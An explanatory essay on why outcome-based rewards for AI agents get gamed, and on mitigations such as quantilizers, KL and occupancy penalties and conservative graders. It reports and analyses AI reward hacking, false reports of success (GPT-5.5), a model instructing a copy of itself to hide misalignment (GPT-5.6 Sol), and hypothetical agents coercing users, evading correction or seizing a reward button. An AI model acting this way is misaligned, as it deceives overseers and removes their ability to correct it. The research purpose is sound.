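Developers have made the fastest progress on tasks they can grade automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving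 rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

The update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, one task was to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the models' designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

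Models are still improving at hard-to-verify work. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But such ratings take expert time and are much coarser than test-suite scores. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The gap between these tasks and easily verified ones could therefore reflect weaker performance, weaker measurement or both.

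### Rewards from measured consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that AI agents should learn mainly from what happens after they act. They say the usual practice relies on "prejudgement", in which an expert judges an agent's proposed action without seeing its result. They argue that this limits how well an agent can perform, because it cannot discover a better strategy if the expert fails to appreciate it.

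They would replace these verdicts with "grounded" rewards, which come from the agent's environment. A fitness assistant's reward could come from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor's from exam results, and a global warming agent's from measured carbon dioxide levels. People can supply grounded rewards too. For example, someone who reports that a cake tasted good is measuring a consequence that an expert approving the recipe could only predict.

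Grading an outcome by measuring it afterwards would help when the outcome is hard to predict but easy to observe. A heart-rate monitor can show that an unfamiliar exercise programme improved someone's fitness, even if every expert would have rejected the programme. But the agent may be able to change the monitor's reading without improving the person's fitness.

No single measure covers everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton sketch a scheme with two levels. At the lower level, the agent tries to raise a reward that combines several measures. At the upper level, the user's feedback adjusts the combination. They suggest that a neural network could do this by taking in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and producing a single number as the reward. In a simple version, the reward is

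r = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ,

where each m is a measure, such as steps taken or hours slept, and each w is its weight. Suppose a user asks to get fitter and the system starts by putting most of the weight on steps. The agent recommends so much walking that the user sleeps badly and complains. The upper level then moves some of the weight from steps to sleep, and the agent changes its advice. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning in this way, and could identify and correct misalignment.

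### Can feedback repair the measures?

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a capable agent could game all of these measures. It could raise the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. It could raise an exam score by bribing the examiner. Better sensors would not prevent all of these plans, because some of them produce a real change that nobody wanted instead of faking the measurement.

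Silver suggested in a podcast that feedback could handle such cases. If an agent began covering the world in paperclips, people would show distress, and the system would choose a different combination of measures. Byrnes answers that the agent could also force people to give positive feedback, or alter them so they showed less distress. A clever method for choosing among the available combinations doesn't help if every one of them rewards something dangerous when an agent pursues it hard enough.

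The argument about look-alike states applies to faked measurements here too, because the reward depends only on readings and feedback. The scheme can still correct a bad choice of measures when the user notices the bad result and can report it freely, as in the example of the tired walker.

Byrnes accepts that developers can build useful and profitable systems without solving this problem. They train an agent and change the reward or the training environment if they dislike what it does. Luo and colleagues did much the same. Their imperfect judge had already raised the robot's success rate by about ten percentage points when they found the wrong-drawer failures and repaired the reward. They could find the fault because the simulator recorded which drawer had opened. Similarly, METR could mark cheating as failure because it looked at how GPT-5.6 Sol had got its answers. The errors went uncorrected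 only while people relied on the same evidence as the grader.

According to Byrnes, this process will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat its developers' corrections as an obstacle. Such an agent would hide what it was doing until nobody could easily switch it off or change it. This prediction is about future agents that learn nearly all their behaviour by reinforcement. Byrnes worries less about today's language models because they take most of their behaviour from human text.

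Even language models show early signs of concealment. METR reports that in some incidents OpenAI shared with it, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But METR said it could become more worried if later models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

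One commenter on Byrnes's essay doubted that gaming the reward would remain harmless to developers' profits for so long. If AI researchers were rewarded for useless papers that looked good, they would produce them, and progress in AI would stall until someone fixed the problem. Developers would then have a commercial reason to solve it before their systems became dangerous. The commenter also pointed out that AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, learned in games where cheating the score was hardly possible.

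Byrnes replied that developers could get around the problem with a reward button. A person would press it only after confirming that a project had succeeded, for example by waiting until a billion dollars was in the bank and investigating how it got there. The person would not need to understand the agent's work, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Because rewards would be rare, the method would require agents that learn from much less feedback than current ones do. It would also fail once an agent could seize the button or coerce the person who presses it.

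The commenter objected that waiting for people to check results would be slow and expensive, and would remove much of the value of automation. Byrnes thought the AI would still do the whole project if people checked only the final result. His view seems right for an umbrella or a bank balance, but less convincing for a drug that causes harm after 20 years, because the person might press the button long before the harm appeared.

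Another reply held that the risk depends on when the repairs stop working. If they fail before AI can automate AI research, developers will have to invest in better methods. If they keep working well beyond that point, AI systems may have time to help solve alignment. The dangerous case is that they fail at or soon after that point, when AI can speed up its own development but its developers can no longer trust its work on safety.

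Byrnes does not expect the reward button to produce good alignment research. An agent would learn to write whatever convinced the person holding the button, and the field's long-running disagreements show that wrong arguments can convince experts. The first commenter thought that in many fields, including research, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. METR's evaluation-design task offers a little support for this view, since METR's staff could recognise designs that were not useful. But METR was testing the models, not training them on the staff's verdicts, so the task did not show whether the staff would see through a design that an agent had optimised to win their approval.

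## Does it help to limit how hard the grade is optimised?

Because a hard search for high grades tends to turn up fakes, some researchers propose accepting an imperfect grader and limiting the search. Taylor and colleagues call this "mild optimization", in which a system stops once it has achieved its goal fairly well instead of looking for the highest possible score. The designers also need a rule for choosing among the plans that pass the threshold, because a fake can pass it too.

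### Choosing at random from the best plans

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises one such rule, Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer". The quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that the designers trust, such as what a person might do in the same situation. It ranks these actions by grade and picks one at random from the top fraction q. To choose from roughly the top 1%, an agent could draw 1,000 actions from the trusted distribution, keep the ten with the highest grades and carry out one at random.

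Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything below the top fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This limit holds even if the grader ranks every harmful action at the top, and nobody has to know which actions are harmful. No other rule achieves a higher average grade with the same limit on harm. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, expected harm would exceed the limit if all the harm lay in that action.

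Suppose again that one plan in 10,000 fakes success and outscores every honest plan. An agent that carries out the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans would choose a fake 63% of the time, but a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% would do so at most 1% of the time. The table shows the trade-off under three more assumptions: the true scores of honest plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the grader ranks those plans correctly, and a fake has a true score of −20.

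| Fraction chosen from | Chance of a fake | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 0.93 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 0.79 |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | −1.10 |
| Top 0.01% | 100% | −20 |

Someone who could measure only the grade would see it rise with each row of the table. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this objection, describing q as a knob that seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until a failure that may be sudden.

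The limit also applies to good plans. If a brilliant plan has one chance in a million under the trusted distribution, choosing from the top 1% raises that to at most one in 10,000. A quantilizer will therefore rarely produce a plan that people almost never come up with, though it can reliably do what people sometimes do well.

### Many steps, and other weak points

The guarantee weakens if the agent quantilizes each step separately. Suppose a fake requires six unusual steps in a row, and a person would take each with probability 1/10, completing the fake once in a million attempts. An agent that chooses from the top 10% at every step could take all six every time, if the grader favours them. Choosing once from the top 10% of complete plans would limit the fake to one in 100,000, but the agent would have to compare whole plans in advance. If the harm adds up from step to step and does not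 depend on the combination of steps, the original limit of 1/q still holds.

Everitt and colleagues applied the idea to corrupted rewards. Their agent looks for states where the observed reward is above a threshold and chooses among them at random. If 100 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9 and at most five of them are corrupt, the average true reward is at least 0.9 × 95% = 0.855. The guarantee becomes much weaker when the agent can't stay in good states for long.

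*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the demonstrations have limited hidden harm on average and the grader can overrate actions by any amount but underrate them only by a limited amount. If the grader can also underrate actions by any amount, the only safe option is to copy the demonstrations. Ordinary behaviour might then have large unseen harms that are offset by equally large unseen benefits, and choosing actions by grade could keep the harms and lose the benefits.

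Carey also tested quantilizers in three games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward instead of moving forward. In all three games, the quantilizers beat the agents that maximised the misleading score, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot at the strictest setting. In pinball, the game that best fitted the theory, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey notes that the agents learned only an approximation of the trusted behaviour, from samples of it. The top 10% of the 380 pinball recordings, for example, would be 38 games.

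A quantilizer might also build another AI that doesn't limit how hard it optimises. MIRI argues that it will avoid this if handing over to a maximiser is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. That seems reasonable for a quantilizer doing a cook's job, but less so for one doing a programmer's, since programmers routinely write and run optimisation software.

### Penalising departures from a reference model

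Developers of language models commonly use a softer restraint. They choose a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and penalise the trained policy for moving away from it. Training maximises

average reward − β KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)).

Here π(x) and π₀(x) are the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference give the answer x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. As with the robot and the drawers, the best policy's probability for each answer is the reference probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference as a prior belief that the reward updates.

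Unlike a quantilizer, this method has no fixed limit on how much more common an answer can become than it is under the reference. Suppose β is 1, honest answers score 1, and the reference gives a fake once in 10,000 answers. If the fake scores 10, it will make up 45% of the best policy's answers, and if it scores 20, it will make up nearly all of them. If every reward were kept between 0 and 1, no answer could become more than e^(1/β) times as common, which is about 2.7 times when β is 1.

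*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely when the grader's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. For example, suppose the grader has a 1/t³ chance of overrating one of the reference's answers by more than t. A policy can copy the reference almost all the time and occasionally give one of the extremely overrated answers. Each policy in this table raises the average reward by at least 10.

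| Overrated by more than | Frequency in the reference | Frequency in the new policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 |

The policy can therefore get arbitrarily high reward with almost no penalty. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, the policy's outputs end up no better than the reference policy's. If the errors were normally distributed, the policy in the first row would have a KL divergence of about 5,000, so the penalty would prevent training from producing it. A quantilizer also works when errors are heavy-tailed, because the grader overrates its choices, on average, by at most 1/q times as much as it overrates the reference policy's.

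If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true quality of the best policy rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. Using the best example 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of about 13. This is reassuring about those reward models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of quality. For some real-world goals, limiting the reward would also change the goal. A trading agent whose reward stops rising at a certain profit has no incentive to seek larger gains, and a similar limit on losses would give it the same reward for a bad day as for a ruinous one.

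Training may not find the policies in the proof, and the formula for the best policy doesn't fully predict what training will find. Developers sometimes reset the reference to the current model during training. In theory, doing this over k rounds has the same effect as dividing β by k. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports significantly higher true reward with resets than with a single stage of training.

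The reference may be an imperfect copy of the people the designers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that an optimiser can exploit strange actions that the copy has not learned to rule out. It proposes a more pessimistic copy that asks for help when it is unsure whether a person would ever take an action. This gives a stronger guarantee, but people may have to keep helping.

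### When the measure tracks the truth only in familiar situations

A penalty on each action can miss small changes that add up. In a simulator of diabetes patients, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step and still move a patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares the states that the two policies reach as well as their actions. It does this using each policy's "occupancy measure", which is the share of time the policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting less.

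They call a measured reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward in the situations the reference policy meets. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference. If the new policy does only things that the reference sometimes does, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

Both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy, and χ² measures how far the occupancy measures differ. With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.375. If r is 0.4 instead, the lower bound is slightly negative, so the formula does not rule out a loss.

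The χ² measure also penalises rare behaviour more heavily than KL does. If the new policy does something 1,000 times as often as the reference, KL weights it by the logarithm of 1,000, about 7, while χ² weights it by about 1,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in several simulators. In one, a robot waters tomatoes but also gets measured reward for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes appear watered. In another, a policy sets restrictions during a pandemic, and the measured reward leaves out the political damage they cause. The table gives true rewards, where higher is better.

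| Policy | Tomatoes | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5.9 | −72.6 | −12.3 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | 2.4 | −599.0 | −29.6 |
| With a KL penalty on actions | 6.3 | −73.4 | −12.2 |
| With a χ² penalty on occupancy | 9.2 | −47.6 | −11.2 |
| Trained on the true reward | 8.5 | −43.4 | −2.7 |

The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in all three. It came close to the best result for glucose, but achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement in the pandemic simulator. The results for each method also use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which an overseer would not have.

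Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train a policy to do well under the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation. Their policies had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. They also found that policies trained by the earlier method still visited situations that the reference policy never reaches, where the correlation gives no information about the true reward. More training of the network that estimates the penalty reduced these visits. Someone still has to choose the correlation, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

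### Accepting only familiar successes

Designers can also make the grader itself more cautious. Taylor and colleagues call classifiers that exclude highly unusual examples "conservative concepts". MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes a sandwich classifier that might reject some good sandwiches to avoid accepting a toxic or otherwise bizarre one.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, built a similar safeguard for language models. A small network learns to predict how a reward model represents typical answers. They use the network's prediction error to measure how unusual a new answer is, and subtract a multiple of that error from the grade. When a model wrote 512 answers to each school mathematics problem and the reward model chose one, accuracy was 71.5%, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer answers. With the safeguard, accuracy with 512 answers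 was 81.1%, close to its peak of 82.6%.

On a much harder set of mixed reasoning problems, the reward model's accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Adding the safeguard raised the final accuracy to 11.0%, but choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model gave 22.1%. The safeguard helps partly by favouring answers in the expected format. Because it detects unfamiliar answers rather than false ones, it works when wrong answers that score highly also look unusual.

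A faked outcome can look typical. In the apricot kitchen, an old recording of a real success matches a known example exactly, while a real apricot with a new bruise does not. A grader that accepts only familiar pictures would score the recording higher. Favouring actions that people commonly take might help, because people rarely tamper with the video feed, even when the resulting picture would look ordinary.

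The trusted examples need not be perfect. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combined a reward that a model could game with a network that learned to distinguish the model's answers from demonstrations. Although 10% of the demonstrations gamed the reward, the trained model rarely did, and it was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward. The paper suggests that once gaming becomes common, the network uses it to identify the model's answers and lowers their reward. This depends on most demonstrations being honest.

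### How often must success already happen?

Limiting optimisation works best when plans from the trusted distribution succeed much more often than they fake success. Suppose one plan in 100 really succeeds and one in 10,000 fakes success. If the grader ranks both kinds above all other plans, a plan chosen at random from the top 1% is a real success about 99% of the time. But if only one plan in a million really succeeds, fakes outnumber real successes by 100 to one. Choosing from a smaller fraction won't help if the grader can't tell real successes from fakes.

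*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about KL penalties, which limit how much a policy changes but not in which direction. The penalties keep cheating rare only if the reference policy rarely cheats and the trained policy stays close to it. A current language model may cheat too often to serve as the reference. GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time on the impossible coding tasks, so a quantilizer that used it as the trusted distribution and chose from the top 10% of its outputs could falsely report success every time on those tasks.

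Designers therefore need to know how often plans from the trusted distribution fake success. They can measure this before the search begins, using slow and expensive checks on people or a weaker AI. If they checked 30,000 randomly chosen plans and found no fakes, they could be about 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. This method would work for apricots that someone can bite, but not for outcomes that even the slow checks cannot reveal.

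## Is the difficulty a fixed cost or the complexity of the goal?

Getting an apricot onto a plate is about as simple as a real-world goal can be, yet the obvious ways of grading it fail when the evidence is faked. Attempts to grade goals that seem far more complicated, such as those involving health or happiness, fail in much the same way. The difficulty may therefore come from grading real-world outcomes at all, rather than from the complexity of the goal.

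In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Alex Turner infers that robust grading has a high fixed difficulty for any real-world goal, and that this is the bottleneck rather than the goal's complexity, meaning how much information it takes to say which outcomes count as success. Turner bases this on researchers' repeated failure to find robust ways to grade goals as different as making diamonds, moving strawberries onto plates and protecting humans.

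If Turner is right, choosing a simpler goal would help very little, and designers might do better to look for methods that don't need a robust grader. If the difficulty mostly grows with complexity, they could start with simple goals and move on to more complex ones.

Turner is describing an agent that searches through plans for the one with the highest grade. Nobody knows how to design such an agent so that it picks a plan that does what its designers wanted and that they could not have specified themselves. A warehouse robot that moves strawberries along a programmed route doesn't meet this standard, because its designers supplied the plan.

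### One strawberry and nothing else

In Turner's version of the strawberry task, an AI must duplicate a strawberry and then do nothing else. The grader only has to tell whether a plan involves anything more than making a strawberry and stopping.

Someone first has to decide whether a duplicate must look the same, taste the same or match the original cell by cell. Even after that, a grader that sees only a photograph can't rule out a wax copy.

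Nobody can make a strawberry without using power, warming the air and moving some equipment, so the instruction to do "nothing else" has to mean "nothing else that matters". A full list of what matters would include people's safety, property and privacy, and much else unrelated to fruit. A short rule such as "move as few atoms as possible" avoids the list, but under that rule poisoning one person would count as a smaller change than heating a building.

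The diamond maximizer avoids this difficulty because its only goal is to make as much diamond as possible, whatever happens to everything else. This makes it a better example of a simple goal than the strawberry task.

A commenter on Arbital's *Complexity of value* made an early version of the fixed-cost argument. The commenter wrote that even if every human were certain they wanted only diamonds, nobody would be ready to commit irrevocably to a particular specification of that goal. The commenter doubted that further complexity changed what people should do.

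The reply was that easily specified small tasks would matter, because people could then build an AI that did only small tasks, but that even small tasks raise the problem. For example, someone would have to get an AI to paint all the cars pink without also filling the galaxy with pink cars. Both sides accepted that simple goals are hard, but they disagreed about how much harder complicated ones are.

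### What a run of failures can show

A simple model separates the two explanations. Suppose that specifying a goal robustly costs

cost = F + m·k,

where F is the fixed cost, k is the complexity of the goal and m is the extra cost of each unit of complexity. Designers succeed if the cost is within their budget, which stands for all the research, data and checking they can afford. The table gives three possible worlds, with invented numbers.

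| World | Diamonds (k = 1) | Strawberry (k = 5) | Human values (k = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 100, m = 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| F = 100, m = 10 | 110 | 150 | 600 |
| F = 10, m = 45 | 55 | 235 | 2,260 |

With a budget of 50, designers fail at every goal in every world. In the first two worlds, the fixed cost alone exceeds the budget, so they would fail whatever m was, and those failures provide no evidence about the effect of m.

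As the third world shows, uniform failure proves only that the simplest goal anyone has tried is too difficult for the budget. To conclude that F is large, we must also assume that this goal has almost no complexity. That is fairly plausible for diamonds, which have a sharp definition, but less so for the strawberry. And if researchers tried the same few approaches on all three goals, the three failures provide little more evidence than one would.

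Progress would be more informative than failure. If the budget rose to 120, designers would succeed at all three goals in the first world but only at diamonds in the other two. A method that worked for diamonds and carried over easily to human values would therefore be good evidence for Turner's view.

The model also shows that "bottleneck" can mean either the first obstacle or the largest part of the difficulty. In the second world, the fixed cost is the first obstacle for every goal, but it makes up only a sixth of the difficulty of specifying human values. Turner's evidence suggests that the fixed cost comes first, but does not show that it is the larger part.

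F does not change with the complexity of the goal, but it can depend on what the overseer can observe and how hard the actor searches. A grader that worked well for choosing among ten plans for the apricot was useless for choosing among 100,000, even though the goal was the same.

### Pointing an AI at anything at all

Nate Soares of MIRI makes a claim that sounds like Turner's. Matthew Barnett quotes him in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) as saying that most of the alignment problem is "about pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", rather than working out what to point it at.

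Soares is discussing the internal structure of an AI, not graders. He expects the first powerful AIs to be tangles of loosely connected mechanisms, with no separate component that holds a goal. Such an AI's eventual goals would depend on how it resolved its internal conflicts as it reflected on itself and changed. For Soares, the diamond maximizer tests whether anyone can build a mind that steadily pursues one chosen objective. Training an AI to care somewhat about diamonds in some situations would not pass this test.

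A perfect grader would not solve Soares's problem, because an AI trained on its scores might still learn a goal other than the one being graded, like the agent that learned to seek red objects instead of doors. An AI that reliably pursued whatever goal its designers gave it would still need a correct goal. These are separate fixed costs, and either could explain why nobody has built a diamond maximizer, so that failure is weaker evidence about grading than it first appears.

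A rough calculation shows why complexity might hardly matter to Soares's problem. Suppose designers have no influence over which goal an AI acquires, and a goal takes 30 bits to specify. If every setting of those bits is equally likely, the AI has about one chance in a billion of acquiring the right goal. The chance is vastly smaller for a goal of 8,000 bits, but both are too small to rely on. Complexity becomes important once designers have some control. If they could reliably set 40 bits, they could specify the 30-bit goal but not the 8,000-bit one.

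### How complicated are human values?

Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity of value* that an AI's goal would have to contain a large amount of information for the AI to act well without learning anything more from people. The measure is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. The article quotes philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. An AI that cared only about happiness might fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness, and it would have no reason to leave them any freedom.

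The argument is that human values contain many independent facts, that no short rule generates those facts, and that a small mistake in describing them can destroy most of the value. In Arbital's example, an AI has only 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness. It might achieve 0% of the value instead of 95% if the missing 50 bytes contained the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy it.

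The case against a short rule is partly a counting argument. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so only about one 1,000-byte string in 10²⁴ can be generated by a program at least ten bytes shorter. That figure applies to strings chosen at random, which human values are not. Tables of planetary positions also look long and irregular, yet a few laws of physics generate them. The counting argument is a reason to doubt any particular short rule, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

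Yudkowsky contrasts values with beliefs. Good reasoning about facts has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, and an AI that learns this in one field can use it in others. If the AI has a false belief about chemistry, its predictions will fail. But if it comes to value carbon atoms when it was meant to value diamonds, its predictions can still be accurate, so they won't push it toward the intended goal.

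For this reason, some researchers say that complexity multiplies the difficulty of giving an AI the right preferences, since the designers have to supply every independent part. Critics answer that training pushes a model toward the right preferences. If a model learns never to lie, it will lose reward on an example where a lie would protect someone from a murderer, so its values will become more detailed as training continues. This seems right for cases that the examples cover and the overseer grades correctly. In the cost model, the dispute is about the size of m, and either side could accept a large F.

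Barnett argues that language models have made human values much easier to specify. Barnett distinguishes three things that people often confuse: an AI that understands human values, a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is, and an AI that cares about what the function measures. An AI that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent. But GPT-4, released in 2023, gave sensible answers when asked whether a described outcome was good. Barnett thought it was on the way to becoming a function about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement, but did not claim that it cared about human values.

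Barnett also argues that researchers at MIRI had expected this step to be hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, because the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to fail so badly at tasks like this.

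The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes a related objection. Engineers train systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can say precisely what those abilities consist of. The difficulty of writing down human preferences is therefore weak evidence that machines can't learn them.

Once a learned function exists, designers can refer to it in a few words instead of writing out its contents, just as a short command can run an enormous program. Arbital's article allows for this, because its thesis covers only goals written directly into an AI, not rules for learning what people want.

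Yudkowsky replied that the argument had been about how much information must end up inside the AI, and that a function also has to exist physically somewhere. An AI could therefore tamper with it, as with the reward button in the apricot kitchen. Barnett answered that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, and that tools that don't pursue their own goals could help people keep control of the feedback.

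Much of this disagreement comes from switching between a description of an outcome and evidence of it. A language model given the description "there is a wax apricot on the plate" can recognize that this isn't what the person wanted, but it can't detect from a convincing picture of the plate that the apricot is wax. Language models have therefore reduced the difficulty that comes from complexity, m, much more than the difficulty that comes from being unable to see what actually happened.

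Tests of judges that grade robots support the same conclusion. An instruction to put a peg in a hole is trivial to understand, but the judges that Navasardyan and colleagues tested could barely tell from a recording whether a robot had followed it.

### Chess, proofs and sorted lists

Some goals have almost no fixed cost. Chess programs search through enormous numbers of positions without finding one that the rules wrongly count as checkmate, because the rules define checkmate.

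The same is true of computer-checked proofs. A proof checker tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof may be far too long for anyone to read, and the AI that wrote it may have searched as hard as it could for something the checker would accept. Neither the length nor the search makes the verdict less reliable, as long as the checker has no bugs.

In both cases, the overseer sees everything that determines success, either the complete list of moves or the complete text of the proof, so it has no latent state to infer. If designers run a chess agent on a computer where it can edit the file that records the board, the agent can fake a win. The goal is as simple as before, but grading is harder. The fixed cost therefore seems to come from outcomes that the overseer can't fully observe and that a strong actor can fake, not from grading itself.

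A proof's intricacy is a property of the solution, not the goal, so long proofs do not show that complicated goals are easy to grade. To see the effect of goal complexity, suppose a designer who wants a list-sorting program asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, so the designer must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

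Two conditions are enough to specify sorting, but a payment system for a bank might need 1,000. If each condition has a 0.1% chance of containing a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the designer gets both sorting conditions right 99.8% of the time but all 1,000 banking conditions right only 37% of the time. The checker can prove that a program meets the stated conditions, but it can't detect that the designer left one out. So m is not close to zero even where observation is perfect and F is close to zero.

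### What happens when a goal leaves something out?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies forgotten conditions mathematically. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The person gives a robot a proxy, a stand-in for the real goal that mentions only some of the attributes. The robot can measure those attributes perfectly, so the model separates the effect of an incomplete goal from the problem of false evidence.

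Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to improve one that the proxy includes.

Their main example is a system that recommends posts to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy counts only revenue and quality, and the system starts with those two at 1 and the other two at 7.

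| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because revenue and quality began too low. It then does harm, even though the proxy score keeps rising. Designers would get the best possible result by stopping partway, but they can't tell from the proxy score when to stop.

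How bad the final result is depends on how far the neglected attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if these attributes can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off. This requires that no gain in some attributes can make up for an unlimited loss in others. For example, the result would not hold if the person was always happy to exchange one unit of diversity for one unit of revenue and the system could make that exchange without limit. They also show that a person can do better by revising the proxy at regular intervals.

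This difficulty comes from complexity, because a goal with one attribute has nothing to leave out. But it does not grow smoothly with k as it does in the simple cost model. A longer list gives designers more chances to forget an attribute, but omitting just one can be ruinous whether the goal has four attributes or 4,000.

The result also explains why the strawberry task is harder than it looks. The person who wants a strawberry also cares about everything else the AI could use up in making one. If the grader scores only the strawberry, the rest are omitted attributes. A narrow task carried out by a powerful agent can therefore have nearly as many relevant attributes as human values do.

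### Small errors in simple goals

Including every attribute isn't enough either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that has passed a test showing its values are close to human values. They call its values catastrophic if optimising them without limit would push human value to its lowest possible level.

One of their examples is a railway junction with two switches, which gives four possible states. People rate them 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The AI agrees about the first three but rates the crash 1, so it will always choose the crash even though it is right about three-quarters of the states. With ten switches there are 1,024 states, so a test that tolerates even 0.1% disagreement could let a catastrophic AI through.

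This number depends on how many states the world has and how many of them people consider perfect, not on how complicated the goal is. If people consider 300 of 1,000 states perfect and rate the others at two or more different levels, an AI has to disagree with people about at least 301 states to be catastrophic. A goal that many states fully satisfy therefore leaves much more room for error than a goal of maximizing something.

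Cross and colleagues prove that, in a continuous world, catastrophic values can pass every test of this kind that allows any error at all. This holds even if the world has only one dimension, such as the position of a dial. They start with the human values and add a very thin spike at the worst point. The spike covers so little of the dial that the test almost never samples it, but a strong enough optimiser will find it.

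They prove a related result for an AI whose objective includes all the right attributes but weights them differently than people do. If a restaurant's AI has both the number of meals and customer satisfaction in its objective, it might serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely. It would never waste resources that could improve both, but it could choose the trade-off people like least.

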